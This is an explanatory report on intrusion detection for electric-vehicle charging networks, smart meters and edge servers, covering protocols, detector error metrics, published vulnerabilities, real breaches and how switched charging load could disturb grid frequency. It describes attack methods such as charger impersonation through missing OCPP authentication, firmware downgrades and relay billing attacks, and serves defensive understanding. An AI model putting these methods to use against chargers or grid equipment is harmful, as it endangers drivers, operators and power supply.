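# Machine-learning intrusion detection for electric vehicle charging networks and the power grid

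## How a charging network works and what an intrusion detector does

An electric vehicle charging network is a group of chargers that one company, the operator, runs over the internet from central software called the management system. Each charger contains a computer, and the management system can start, limit or stop the flow of power at every charger on the network. Utilities have similar control through smart meters, the networked electricity meters in homes and businesses, since many models can disconnect a building's supply on a remote command. Anyone who gains control of enough of this equipment can switch a large amount of electrical load, so researchers and operators want intrusion detectors for it. An intrusion detector is software that labels activity as normal or suspicious. Machine-learning detectors learn to make this distinction from recorded examples of activity, whereas older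 detectors rely on rules and attack signatures that engineers write by hand.

According to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026), the world had more than 7 million public charging points at the end of 2025, over 65% of them in China. Operators added nearly 1.8 million of these during the year, which is consistent with the figure of about 5.2 million at the end of 2024 cited in *A Hybrid Intrusion Detection System for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure* (Joglekar, Eze and colleagues, 2026). There are also more than 43 million private charging points, most of them at home, and owners worldwide charge privately almost three-quarters of the time. The average public point can deliver nearly 50 kW, so all of them together could in principle draw about 350 GW. Actual demand is far lower. In Europe, the IEA estimates that public charging points are in use about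 10% of the time.

### From plug-in to payment

While a charger is idle, it regularly sends status messages to the management system, including a "heartbeat" that shows it is still online. Chargers and the management system communicate through the Open Charge Point Protocol (OCPP), while chargers and vehicles use a separate standard, ISO 15118. *EVECTOR* (2026), a paper about a tool for analysing attacks on charging systems, traces a session from parking to receipt and shows that both protocols are in use at the same time for almost all of it.

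When the driver plugs in, two signal wires in the cable, the Control Pilot and the Proximity Pilot, confirm the connection and the charging mode. The grid delivers alternating current, but the battery needs direct current. With most home chargers, the vehicle does the conversion. The charger only has to signal a maximum current on the Control Pilot wire, and the vehicle draws up to that amount. A fast charger converts the current itself, so it and the vehicle have to exchange electrical limits before any power flows, as *Market-Analysis-Driven Methodology for Assessing Charging Station Cybersecurity* (2026) explains. In Europe, ISO 15118 is the leading standard for that exchange.

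The driver can pay for charging directly at the charger, for example by credit card, or use Plug & Charge, in which the vehicle identifies itself. *Charge It to My Neighbor* (2025) describes the steps. The vehicle presents a contract certificate, a digital document that ties it to a payment contract. The charger replies with a string of random bytes, and the vehicle uses its private key to prove that the certificate belongs to it. The charger and the management system then complete the authorisation over OCPP.

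Drivers often have a contract with a different company from the one that runs the charger. Roaming services pass authorisations and bills between these companies, much as mobile phone networks do. Some roaming services can also affect charging power. The *ChargingProfiles module* of the Open Charge Point Interface, a roaming protocol, lets parties such as mobility providers send charging schedules to chargers they do not operate.

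Once the session has authorisation, the vehicle and the fast charger agree on power. *Quantifying Realizable Flexibility Limits in Fast and Ultra-Fast EV Charging* (2026) sets out the sequence:

1. In Charge Parameter Discovery, the vehicle reports its battery limits and the charger returns its own, which together fix the range of possible power.
2. A Power Delivery message opens the flow.
3. Current Demand messages then repeat in a loop. In each cycle the vehicle's battery controller requests a current, and the charger adjusts its output to follow the request within its own limits.
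4. When the battery reaches its target, the vehicle sends a Power Delivery message with the value "stop". The charger ramps the current down and closes the session.

Power is voltage times current, so a request for 125 amperes at 400 volts amounts to 50 kW. The vehicle normally determines how the power varies during a charging session, but the power cannot exceed the charger's limit, which the management system can lower remotely.

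It does so over OCPP. *Introduction to OCPP* (Driessen, 2026) describes the protocol as covering authorising and stopping sessions, managing energy flow and monitoring the charger's health. *What is new in OCPP 2.0.1* (2023), from the Open Charge Alliance, the industry body that maintains the protocol, groups these functions into blocks, only some of which affect the power. The table lists these blocks next to the ISO 15118 messages.

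| Message or function | Link | Effect on power |
|---|---|---|
| Charge Parameter Discovery | ISO 15118 | Sets the possible range |
| Power Delivery | ISO 15118 | Starts or stops the flow |
| Current Demand | ISO 15118 | Sets the current, cycle by cycle |
| Smart charging profile | OCPP | Limits current or power over time |
| Remote start and stop | OCPP | Begins or ends a session |
| Change of availability | OCPP | Can take a charger out of service |
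| Firmware update | OCPP | None at once, but replaces the software that controls the charger |
| Authorisation | OCPP | None directly, but a refusal prevents charging |
| Metering, status, tariffs, diagnostics | OCPP | None directly |

A charging profile can stop a car from charging, even though it looks like routine scheduling data. In *Smart Charging & Profiles*, documentation from the charger maker Easee, a default profile of 0 amperes overrides a session profile of 20 amperes, and the car does not charge. Raising load is harder than cutting it because a profile only sets a maximum current, and a car with a full battery draws nothing however high that maximum is.

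OCPP 2.1, the newest version of the protocol, was released in January 2025 with two-way charging and control functions for grid resources, according to Open Charge Alliance's *OCPP 2.1 is now available!* (2025). Open Charge Alliance's *What's New OCPP 2.1* (2024), a set of slides from the drafting stage, describes a mode in which the management system sends a target for charging the battery or discharging it into the grid. Much of the market still uses older versions. Open Charge Alliance's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 207 new certificates for OCPP 1.6, a version from 2015, and 79 for OCPP 2.0.1, although the number for 2.0.1 had nearly doubled in a year. Certificates count products, not installed chargers, so they are only a rough guide to which versions are in use.

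Grid operators and utilities are at the far end of the chain. A utility can send settings to the management system through a grid automation standard such as IEC 61850. The management system then passes them to the charger over OCPP 2.1, and the charger communicates with the vehicle over ISO 15118-20, the edition that supports two-way power flow. *OCPP and IEC 61850*, a paper written by the engineering consultancy DNV with the alliance, outlines how utilities could use this route to manage vehicles as grid resources.

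All these parties depend on the trust between the charger and the management system. Once the management system has authenticated itself, it can use every function on the charger. Open Charge Alliance's *OCPP Security Operations Guide* (2026) lists switching power at many chargers at once as one function that would benefit from tighter access control. The guide adds that any system an operator puts between the charger and the management system gets the same access.

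### Edge servers and smart meters

An edge server is a computer at or near a charging site that controls equipment or analyses data locally. Many sites have one between the chargers and the central system. If ten cars arrive together at a car park with ten 50 kW chargers and a 200 kW grid connection, something has to hold the total to 200 kW, even when the internet link fails. The OCPP 1.6 specification, in its *Introduction & Scope*, provides for an optional "local controller" on the premises, between the chargers and the central system, that controls the chargers' power by sending its own OCPP messages.

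Lost connections are normal in a charging network. ECOS's *How to make electric vehicle chargers more reliable* (2025), from an environmental group that works on technical standards, describes charging networks as large distributed computer systems in which temporary outages are bound to happen. It also notes that OCPP defines only the charger's communication interface, so manufacturers decide much of the rest. One manufacturer's help page, *ChargePilot® Fallback Mechanism*, describes a site controller that keeps charging when the central system is unreachable and stores transaction records until the connection returns. If the building's energy management system stops renewing the controller's power limit, the controller falls back to a fixed limit minus an allowance for the building's other loads. EVC-net's *External Charge Profiles* describes another on-site controller, which accepts limits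 from its own management screen, the central system or a local programming interface, and can reserve at least 6 amperes for each vehicle.

In July 2026 the Open Charge Alliance's *Networking / Local Controller Task Group* was still working on common requirements for how such controllers should behave, including when offline. Sites can also carry traffic other than OCPP. The installation in *Enabling Intelligent Bidirectional Charging* (2026) links edge devices, apps and central software with MQTT, a lightweight messaging protocol common in connected devices. A detector at the site may therefore have to interpret several protocols.

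Smart meters form a separate network with a similar structure. The utility collects readings and sends commands to its meters through central software called the head-end. Depending on the meter model, these commands can change tariffs, update firmware and disconnect or reconnect the supply. The head-end can cut off a whole building, but it cannot set one car to charge at half power, as a charging management system can. A home charger's load can therefore be controlled remotely through either system, and the two are usually run by different companies.

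The two networks can also connect inside the building. Many smart meters have a local port that lets other devices access the readings. In the local load-balancing mode of OCPP 2.1, a meter measures the building's consumption and the vehicle charges or discharges to offset it. A false reading would then directly cause the vehicle to charge or discharge at the wrong power.

### How a grid stays in balance

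Power lines store almost no energy, so generation has to match load from second to second. The grid's frequency, normally 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America, shows whether it does. If load exceeds generation, the missing energy comes out of the spinning turbines and generators, which slow down, and the frequency falls. If a large load suddenly disappears, they speed up and the frequency rises. How fast the frequency changes depends on the size of the imbalance and the grid's spinning mass.

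Grid operators correct these deviations with reserves. The containment reserve is generation or storage that reacts within seconds and stops the frequency from moving further. Slower restoration reserves take over in the following minutes and return the frequency to its normal value. In continental Europe, the containment reserve can cover a sudden loss of 3,000 MW, roughly the output of two big nuclear reactors.

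Chargers can also be part of the reserve. The Open Charge Alliance slides describe two modes. In one, the management system keeps sending new limits so that vehicles follow the grid frequency. In the other, the charger measures the frequency itself and responds along a preset curve. This makes detection harder, because hundreds of chargers that change power at the same moment may be providing a service that the grid operator pays for.

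Reserves keep the whole grid in balance, but individual lines and transformers also have limits. To stay within them, operators follow the N-1 rule, which requires the system to survive the loss of any one component without overloading the others. Suppose a town is served only by two parallel lines that can each carry 100 MW. The operator plans for a total flow of 100 MW so that either line can carry all of it if the other fails. The rule works well for a tripped line or a broken generator, but it covers thousands of small loads switching together on one false command only if their combined effect is no worse than a loss the operator already plans for.

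### What a detector watches and how it learns

A network-based detector examines the timing, size and origin of messages between computers, and their content when encryption does not hide it. A host-based detector examines data from the device itself, such as event logs, processor activity and power consumption. Joglekar and colleagues combine the two. They place a network-based detector at the management system, where it can detect attacks that involve several chargers, and a host-based detector at each charger, where it can detect a hidden program that produces little traffic. If either detector raises an alarm, their design treats the event as malicious and alerts the network administrator, who decides what to do.

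Detectors also differ in how they learn. A supervised classifier trains on examples labelled as normal or as a known attack. It may report only whether there is an attack, or it may name the type. It is weak against attacks that resemble nothing in its training data. An anomaly detector trains on normal activity alone and flags whatever departs from it, so it has some chance of catching new attacks. However, it is also more likely to raise false alarms over harmless changes, such as a new car model with an unusual charging curve or a tariff change that shifts charging to midnight.

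Most research uses classifiers. In *Cybersecurity of Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure*, Bean and Manias (2026) surveyed the field and found only a few studies that attempt true anomaly detection. They also call labelling a weak point, because people make mistakes and automatic labelling has its own limits. A classifier trained on wrong labels will repeat those errors.

### Counting a detector's errors

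Every decision of a detector falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is an attack that raises an alarm, and a false negative (FN) is an attack that does not. A false positive (FP) is an alarm about a normal event, and a true negative (TN) is a normal event that passes without one. Three measures follow from these counts:

- Recall, the share of attacks that the detector flags: TP / (TP + FN)
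- Precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks: TP / (TP + FP)
- False-positive rate, the share of normal events that it wrongly flags: FP / (FP + TN)

Suppose a network handles 100,000 charging sessions, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | Attack | Normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 (TP) | 999 (FP) | 1,094 |
| No alarm | 5 (FN) | 98,901 (TN) | 98,906 |
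| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Precision is 95 / 1,094, or about 9%. More than nine in ten alarms are false, even though the detector misses few attacks and wrongly flags only one normal session in a hundred. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is misleading here because the detector scores 99.0%, while a program that never raised an alarm would score 99.9%.

The cause is the rarity of attacks. If p is the share of events that are attacks, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

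precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

In a test where half the sessions are attacks, the same detector has a precision of 99%. To reach even 50% precision on the network above, it would need a false-positive rate below one in a thousand. A precision figure therefore means little unless the reader also knows the proportion of attacks in the data.

Combining detectors also changes these numbers. When an alarm from either of two detectors is enough to flag an event, as in the design of Joglekar and colleagues, the pair catches every attack that either detects, but their false alarms also add up. If two detectors each wrongly flag 1% of normal events, independently, together they flag 1.99%.

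A detector's measured performance also depends on what counts as one event. If it classifies packets individually, a flood of 10,000 packets counts as 10,000 attacks, though the operator would see only one, so the detector can reach a high recall by catching one noisy attack many times. Making more decisions also produces more false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a detector that classifies each charger once a second would produce about 864 false alarms per charger per day.

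## How attackers get into chargers, smart meters and edge servers

The events a detector must recognise depend on how attackers get into the equipment. A public charger stands unattended in a car park for years, with a cable that anyone can plug into and a data connection back to the operator. Home chargers and smart meters sit in garages and hallways, and few owners think of them as computers that need updates.

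Chargers, smart meters and edge servers usually last much longer than a phone or laptop, and a manufacturer may stop supplying security fixes long before the owner replaces them. Fixes also arrive slowly, because a failed update can leave a charger out of action until a technician visits. Different brands often use the same communication chips and software libraries, so one flaw can affect several brands. Above all, an attacker who steals an administrator's login for the management system can control the whole network without breaking into any charger.

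Attackers may want free electricity, payment details or a large load to switch on and off. Charging records are also useful to spies. Eli Smadja, an analyst at the security company Check Point, says in *Ładowarka jak trojan. Cybersabotaż energetyki staje się realny* (Rzeczpospolita, 2026) that a hijacked charging account can reveal where a driver lives and works and which routes they take. The Polish newspaper article also covers a study by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which found weaknesses in almost every part of the charging system, from the link between vehicle and charger to billing and remote administration.

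Most of what is known about these weaknesses comes from researchers who attacked equipment they owned or had permission to test. These tests prove that a flaw is real but provide much less evidence of how many chargers an attacker could reach at once, which is what matters for the grid.

### The charging cable

A fast charger's cable carries data as well as power, so it is also a network port. The data connection should reach only the software that negotiates the charging session, but in tests by ElaadNL (2024), a Dutch research centre for smart charging, two chargers also exposed the page operators use to configure them. An attacker could take control of either charger by guessing the page's password through repeated attempts or by exploiting a flaw in the page.

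ElaadNL considered most home chargers safe from this attack, because few alternating-current models supported such complex communication in 2024. It expected that to change as two-way charging and Plug & Charge spread. BSI's study also describes cases where researchers ran malicious code on a charger or manipulated its communication chips through the cable alone.

The messages on the cable often have no protection either. ISO 15118 offers encryption and certificates, but many fast chargers still use DIN 70121, an older standard with neither. *HotWire* (2026), a paper on attacks against DIN 70121, cites a large measurement in which about 88% of public charging stations did not use the security mechanisms of ISO 15118 or TLS, the encryption used for web pages. With DIN 70121, a charger can read a vehicle's identifier but cannot verify it, and someone with access to the connection can alter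 the messages.

*Charge It to My Neighbor*, presented by Jakob Low and three colleagues in August 2026, describes a relay attack that works despite the certificates used in Plug & Charge. The signature a vehicle uses to identify itself does not show which charger requested it, so an attacker can pass a request from a real charger to a victim's car elsewhere and return the car's answer. The victim is then billed for the attacker's electricity.

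The attack in *Attacker charges, someone else pays* (Laskov, 2026) requires a valid charger certificate, which could come from a hacked charger, and the attacker has to plug a fake charger into the victim's car. Laskov described the attack as unmitigated in September 2026. Because it requires physical contact, the attacker can steal from only one car at a time, and gains no control over the network. However, the attack means that the keys inside one compromised charger can be useful elsewhere.

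### Local wireless and the contest results

Many home chargers have Bluetooth or Wi-Fi so that an installer or owner can set them up from a phone. If the charger does not properly check who is connecting, a person on the pavement can do the same. At Pwn2Own Automotive 2024, a contest that pays for previously unknown flaws in vehicle equipment, the Dutch team Computest Sector 7 used Bluetooth to take control of an Autel home charger in this way.

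The January 2026 edition in Tokyo paid $1,047,000 for 76 flaws in chargers, in-car entertainment systems and other targets. Contestants took control of charging equipment from several manufacturers, including Alpitronic, Autel, ChargePoint and Phoenix Contact. They had prepared their attacks on their own units, and at the contest they had the equipment in front of them, with access to its ports, wireless interfaces or local network. The organiser reports the flaws to the manufacturers and gives them time to fix them before it publishes details.

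These results are good evidence that a skilled team can break into most popular models. A contest attack usually compromises only one charger, though, and a single home charger has little effect on the grid. The danger grows when attackers can reach a flaw from the internet or when one charger can infect others.

Attackers can reach some flaws in charger hardware over a network. *Schneider Electric EVLink WallBox (Update A)*, an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes software weaknesses that could let an attacker control the charger remotely. One is that the software doesn't block operating-system commands inserted into ordinary input. CISA gave the product a severity score of 8.6 out of 10. Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *[Control systems] CISA ICS security advisories (AV26–241)* (2026) lists advisories that CISA published in March 2026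 on two Siemens Heliox fast chargers, a 40 kW mobile model and a 180 kW model.

### Firmware updates and the four-vendor worm

An operator normally updates a charger's firmware by sending the charger a download address for the new version. If the charger does not check the manufacturer's digital signature, it will install whatever file is at that address. Malicious firmware is worse than a stolen password because it can survive a restart, send normal readings to the operator and block later updates.

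Attackers can get around a firmware signature check by installing an old version with known flaws, because its signature is still valid. At Pwn2Own Automotive 2025, the French company Synacktiv took over a Tesla wall charger through its cable after making it install an older version. Chargers can prevent this by refusing any version older than the one they run.

Researchers can also use firmware to search for flaws without needing many chargers. They can copy it from one unit and "rehost" it, which means running it on an ordinary computer that imitates the charger's hardware. Automated tools can then send it huge numbers of malformed messages and record which ones make it crash.

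Researchers used rehosted firmware for an attack they demonstrated at the Black Hat 2026 security conference. According to iTnews' *Researchers chain Tesla charger bug into a four-vendor EV worm* (2026), they combined a flaw in a Tesla charger with other flaws to build a worm that affected four vendors' products. A worm is a program that copies itself between devices without further help from the attacker.

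This matters more for grid security than another single takeover because it undermines the assumption that a mix of brands will stop an infection from spreading. To spread in the field, such a worm would need an exploitable flaw in each brand it infects and a network path from one charger to another. Operators can remove many of those paths by letting each charger communicate only with the management system. It is harder for a worm to spread between public chargers on separate mobile connections than between chargers on the same garage network.

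### The OCPP link

The connection between charger and management system is the most valuable target outside the operator's own offices. OCPP's newer versions protect it better, as Bean and Manias show in their comparison. Their list of authentication methods covers how drivers identify themselves, for example by card or PIN. The charger has to prove its own identity separately, and OCPP defines three security profiles for this:

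- Profile 1 uses a password but no encryption, so it is suitable only inside a network that is already secure, such as a private tunnel.
- Profile 2 adds TLS. The management system proves its identity with a certificate, and the charger sends its password over the encrypted connection.
- Profile 3 replaces the password with a certificate for the charger, so both sides prove their identity cryptographically.

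| | OCPP 1.6 | OCPP 2.0.1 | OCPP 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | TLS optional | TLS 1.2 or later, except under profile 1 | TLS 1.2 or later, except under profile 1 |
| Charger's proof of identity | Optional; a later security supplement added the profiles | Password or certificate | Password or certificate |
| Driver's identification | RFID card | RFID card, credit card, PIN | RFID card, credit card, PIN |
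| Signed firmware | Through the security supplement | In the standard | In the standard |
| Support for ISO 15118 | No | Yes | Yes |

The biggest difference in security is between OCPP 1.6 and the other versions. An operator can run version 1.6 with no encryption or password, in which case the management system identifies a charger only by the identifier in the web address. Version 2.1 adds little protection over 2.0.1. Bean and Manias note that both accept TLS 1.2, which has known weaknesses in many configurations.

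Connections that use a newer version of OCPP may still be insecure. Rzeczpospolita reports that BSI found many OCPP installations still running without TLS because operators want to remain compatible with existing equipment. *EmuOCPP*, a paper about a testing framework that imitates networks of hundreds of chargers on one computer, describes five attacks on OCPP 1.6, 2.0 and 2.0.1. In some, an attacker positioned between the charger and the management system exploits an upgrade or downgrade of the security profile. In others, the attacker impersonates a charger by exploiting gaps in the rules for what happens when a charger starts up.

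OCPP 1.6 does not define what a management system should do when a second connection uses the identifier of a charger that is already online, according to research by the Israeli company SaiFlow (The Hacker News, 2023). Some systems drop the old connection and accept the new one. On those systems, an attacker who knows a charger's identifier can disconnect the real charger and take its place.

### CISA's advisories of February and March 2026

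Three years later, the same problem appeared in commercial platforms. Between 26 February and 19 March 2026, CISA published advisories on 11 charging platforms. The reports came from Khaled Sarieddine and Mohammad Ali Sayed, researchers at Concordia University in Canada, who had found the same four types of flaw in each platform. CISA's *CTEK Chargeportal* (2026) gives the severity of each flaw on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10:

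- Missing authentication (9.4). Anyone who knows a charger's identifier can connect to the management system and send or receive OCPP messages as that charger.
- Unlimited login attempts (7.5). An attacker can guess credentials or flood the system until real chargers can no longer report to it.
- Weak session handling (7.3). The newest connection under an identifier displaces the real charger and receives the commands meant for it.
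- Exposed identifiers (6.5). Public charging maps on the web show the identifiers that chargers use to log in.

These flaws are more dangerous in combination. An attacker can find a charger's identifier on a map and connect under it without a password, which disconnects the real charger. If the operator then orders that charger to reduce its current from 32 to 10 amperes, the order goes to the attacker, who can confirm it while the real charger continues at 32. A detector that checks only the format would accept each message as valid. A sudden change of network address, or two connections under one identifier, would be a better clue.

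The flaws clearly allow an attacker posing as a charger to send false data and disrupt service. CISA warns that the missing authentication can also lead to unauthorised control of charging infrastructure, but its descriptions do not explain how an attacker posing as a charger could send commands that real chargers obey. Whether an attacker could use the flaws to switch thousands of chargers on or off depends on the design of each platform.

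| Advisory date | Platform | Vendor's response or status |
|---|---|---|
| 26 February | Mobility46, EV Energy, SWITCH EV, Chargemap, EV2GO, CloudCharge | No reply to CISA |
| 3 March | ePower, Mobiliti | No reply to CISA |
| 3 March | Everon | Platform closed on 1 December 2025 |
| 19 March | CTEK Chargeportal | Retirement planned for April 2026 |
| 19 March | IGL-Technologies eParking.fi | Servers updated |

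Coyle (2026), in *10 Advisories and 3 Updates Published*, a commentary on CISA's February advisories, suspects that the six foreign vendors may not have responded to CISA because they distrust the US administration. The later advisories weaken that explanation somewhat, since they include plans from two foreign vendors, CTEK of Sweden and IGL-Technologies of Finland. GCVE's *Mobiliti e-mobi.hu Missing Authentication for Critical Function* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, still carried the note in October that Mobiliti had not responded. A vendor that did not respond may have fixed its servers without announcing it, so the lack of a response does not prove that a platform is still vulnerable.

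The only detailed repair on record comes from IGL-Technologies. CISA's *IGL-Technologies eParking.fi* (2026) describes stronger authentication, a list of approved chargers, limits on the number of requests, and better automatic monitoring for abnormal network activity. Chargers on the company's encrypted OCPP servers were never vulnerable. The first three measures stop an attacker without having to recognise an attack. A detector is a poor substitute for them because recognising attacks on an unprotected system is much harder.

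These platforms run on the vendor's servers, so customers cannot install a patch themselves. The vendor can protect every connected charger at once if the chargers support the stronger login. CISA also gives its standard advice to keep control systems off the public internet. This is difficult for chargers spread across a country, but an operator can put them on a private mobile network or a virtual private network (VPN).

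CVSS scores measure how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much damage it can do to the affected system, but not how many chargers or megawatts are at risk. Scores can vary with the assessor. CISA gave Everon's missing authentication 9.4, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 9.8 because it assumed a greater loss of service. GCVE's *Everon api.everon.io Missing Authentication for Critical Function* (2026) lists both scores and an estimated chance of about 0.7% that the flaw will be exploited within 30 days. CISA had no reports of exploitation when it published the March advisories. The low estimate and lack of reports are mildly reassuring, but public monitoring could easily miss an attack on one company's private servers.

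### One cause or many?

Eleven separately branded products have the same four flaws, which is unusual. Coyle (2026), in *Review*, asks whether they all use the same core technology. If they do, one vendor's fix could help many operators, and one attack tool would work on all 11 products. But the flaws could also have arisen separately, because OCPP 1.6 lets a system run without authentication and doesn't specify how to handle duplicate connections. Developers who implement only the minimum could each end up with the same flaws.

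In *Plug and prey*, Sayed, Sarieddine and colleagues (2026) had used six unnamed management products to examine design flaws that let attackers hijack chargers. Coyle suspects that these were the six platforms in the February advisories. If so, the researchers had a tested method and then applied it to more platforms.

Most of the jump in charger advisories in early 2026 comes from two people who repeated one set of checks, so it is little evidence that artificial intelligence has accelerated the discovery of flaws. The Black Hat researchers relied on rehosted firmware, a form of automation that predates current AI models. A fair test of AI's effect would compare the number of distinct flaws found each year with similar testing effort, and the charger advisories do not provide that data. However, AI agents are well suited to repeating checks across many similar platforms, so the rate of discovery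 could rise quickly.

### Management systems, apps and suppliers

The management system has staff accounts, web pages, databases and connections to other companies, so attackers can break into it as they would any business, by phishing, trying reused passwords or exploiting unpatched servers. But here, an attacker who controls an administrator's account can send real commands through the normal channel, and chargers would normally accept them. Encryption does not prevent this, because the commands come from the legitimate management system.

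Operators can reduce the damage by requiring a second login factor and separating duties, so that a support agent who can restart one charger cannot change the power of all of them. A limit on how many chargers one account can switch per minute would also give staff time to react. Such limits work even if the attacker's commands look normal to a detector.

Attackers can also send the same commands through mobile apps. When a driver taps "start", the app sends a request to a server, which must check that the user may control that charger before passing on the command. In an earlier study, *Investigating the Security of EV Charging Mobile Applications as an Attack Surface*, Sarieddine and colleagues examined 31 widely used charging apps and found missing checks on users and vehicles that could let an attacker hijack other people's sessions. The weakness was mostly in the service behind the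 app, so drivers could not avoid it by securing their phones.

Attackers can get an operator's data, and sometimes access to its systems, through its suppliers without attacking the operator directly. iMagazine's *Włamanie do Fakturownia.pl uderza w kierowców EV* (October 2026) reported that hackers had copied the database of Fakturownia.pl, a Polish invoicing service. The leak included the charging operator GreenWay's customer data and invoices from 2018 to 2023. An invoicing service should have no way to control chargers, but maintenance contractors and firmware suppliers often can control them, so operators have to treat these suppliers' accounts like their own administrators' accounts.

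### Smart meters

Remote disconnection is the smart meter function that poses the greatest security risk. Utilities use it when a customer moves out or does not pay. An attacker who could send the disconnect command to many meters would black out homes without first disturbing the grid. The attacker could also reconnect the homes all at once, which would add a sudden load.

Individual meters are poor targets for this purpose. Well-designed ones encrypt their messages and accept a disconnection command only from an authorised sender, and each meter has its own key. The keys must differ because anyone can take a meter off a wall and study it. In 2016, the press reported that the British intelligence agency GCHQ had intervened in the design of the country's smart meters over concerns that one key would protect all of them.

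The head-end is a better target because it is already authorized to send commands. A stolen account there defeats the encryption, just as a stolen account in a charging management system does. For this reason, Great Britain adds a check outside the utility. The Data Communications Company, which carries messages between energy suppliers and meters, can hold back commands when their number exceeds a preset threshold. The check is much simpler than a learned detector, but an attacker inside one supplier cannot turn it off.

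Many meters also pass messages to each other by radio, so malware that exploits a flaw in them could spread like the charger worm. In 2009, Mike Davis of the security company IOActive presented a simulation, based on flaws in a real meter model, in which a worm infected about 15,000 of 22,000 meters within a day. Meter security has changed since then.

Most real attacks have aimed to lower electricity bills. In a 2010 bulletin, the FBI described widespread meter fraud at a utility in Puerto Rico. It believed that customers had paid insiders to reprogram meters to record less electricity, using the optical port on the front, which required no remote access. False readings cost a utility money and can also cause errors in any system that uses meter data to plan or control load. A detector at the head-end may not flag the messages, because the meter sends them with valid credentials. To detect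 the fraud, it would have to compare the readings with those of neighbouring meters or of the transformer that feeds them.

### Edge servers and the attack in Poland

An edge server connects a site's equipment to outside networks, so it tends to have more access than any device behind it. Installers often set up a remote login for maintenance, which makes the server an easy target if the login page is open to the internet and the factory password still works. An intruder may use the server for crimes unrelated to electricity. In 2024, Japanese media reported that attackers had hijacked about 800 remote monitoring devices at solar plants and used some of them to help steal from bank accounts.

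More serious, coordinated attacks on 29 December 2025 hit more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company and a large heat and power plant that supplies almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, investigated the attacks. The attackers wanted to destroy systems and did not ask for money.

At the wind and solar farms, the attackers got in through internet-facing devices that combined a firewall with remote access and accepted logins without a second factor. CERT Polska noted that reusing accounts and passwords across sites was common in the industry, so one set of credentials could open many of them. Behind the firewall, the attackers found control equipment with default logins. They loaded damaged firmware onto some controllers, deleted files on others, and reset communication devices so that nobody could reach them remotely.

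The farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating electricity because local control worked without the remote connection. Similarly, a well-designed charging site keeps charging when it cannot reach the management system. Repairs at the farms were still costly, because technicians cannot restore damaged controller firmware over a network that no longer works.

At the heat and power plant, the attackers had been inside the network for a long time and had stolen information before they tried to run a program that erases data. Security software on the plant's computers blocked the program, and the heat supply continued. This automated response prevented damage, but it acted on office-type computers and not on a turbine or boiler, where a wrong decision would have had physical consequences.

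Like charging networks, the energy sites attacked in Poland were numerous, small and unattended, with standard hardware, shared credentials and remote access for maintenance, although the equipment was not for charging. The attack is the strongest evidence that capable groups will target large numbers of small energy sites. It is weaker evidence that they can use such sites to manipulate the grid, since the attackers broke the controllers and no generation was lost.

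### Documented attacks on charging networks

The known attacks on charging networks have done much less than the laboratory demonstrations would allow. The table gives four of the better-documented cases.

| Date | Target | Way in | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Chargers on the Moscow–St Petersburg motorway | Access kept by a Ukrainian component supplier, according to the Russian owner | Chargers out of service, political messages on screens |
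| April 2022 | Council chargers on the Isle of Wight, UK | A web address that the screens displayed | Pornographic website on screens |
| October 2026 | GreenWay customers, Poland | Invoicing supplier | Leaked customer data and invoices |
| November 2026 | Chargemap users | Old technical interface | Stolen account data |

The Russian case is the only one of the four in which the attackers deliberately stopped cars from charging. The supplier already had access, so the attack did not need a flaw in OCPP. In several European countries, criminals have placed stickers with false payment codes on public chargers. The stickers send drivers to a fake payment page without the criminals having to break into the charger.

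Chargemap, a French service that helps drivers find and pay for charging, confirmed the November breach to its users. The attacker took data on 8 November, according to *Chargemap Breach Exposes User Emails and Password Hashes* (Touil, 2026). *Piratage de Chargemap, qui est concerné et que faire ?* (24matins, 2026) reports that the company noticed abnormal activity on 10 November, closed the vulnerability on 12 November and sent warnings on 18 November. The exposed data may include names, email addresses, phone numbers, birth dates, home cities and password hashes, which are scrambled passwords that an attacker can sometimes recover by guessing. Chargemap said that bank details, invoices, charging histories, postal addresses and charging card numbers were safe. It did not publish the number of affected accounts, and former customers may not have received a warning.

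Chargemap was also one of the six platforms in CISA's February advisories, but the public accounts do not support a link between those flaws and the theft. CISA described flaws in the connection that chargers use, whereas Chargemap attributed the theft to an old interface. The attacker took user records, and 24matins mentions no effect on charging.

*Vulnerability Research Update* (Sayed and Sarieddine, 2026) mentions that thousands of Wallbox chargers were recalled in the UK in 2024 over fears that attackers could use them against the national grid. The recall was a precaution, so it does not count as an incident.

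Poland's digital ministry told Rzeczpospolita that the national response team at the research institute NASK had found no security incidents involving chargers by July 2026. This could mean that attackers have had little interest in chargers, or that operators miss some attacks. A charger that stops working after an attack looks much like one with a broken modem, and an operator that keeps few logs will probably replace the part and close the ticket. Better detection would help show which explanation is right, and would probably increase the number of reported incidents at first.

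## What compromised chargers could do to the power grid

In the attacks documented so far, intruders stole data, changed what screens displayed and put some chargers out of service. The larger danger is a load-altering attack, in which someone switches many electrical loads at chosen times to disturb the grid. No publicly documented blackout has come from such an attack. Attackers cut off more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine in 2015, but they did it by breaking into the utilities' control systems and opening switches there.

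The evidence on load-altering attacks comes from simulations, and the results depend heavily on the model of the grid. An attacker could make one sudden change in load to move the grid's frequency, switch load on and off repeatedly to make the grid oscillate, or shift load between locations to overload lines.

### A sudden step in load

When load suddenly exceeds generation, the frequency starts to fall at the rate

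df/dt = f0 × ΔP / (2 × E)

where f0 is the normal frequency, ΔP is the sudden change in load and E is the energy stored in the rotation of the grid's turbines and generators. The 2 is there because rotational energy depends on the square of speed, so a 1% drop in speed releases about 2% of the energy. A sudden loss of load makes the frequency rise at the same rate. The arithmetic is the same whoever gives the command, including an operator that shuts down its own chargers after an alarm.

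If a 50 Hz grid stores 200 gigawatt-seconds (GW·s), enough to supply 1 GW for 200 seconds, a sudden 1 GW shortfall makes the frequency fall at 50 × 1 / (2 × 200), or 0.125 Hz per second. At that rate, it would reach 49 Hz in eight seconds. In practice, the containment reserve begins to act well before then, so the formula gives only the initial rate.

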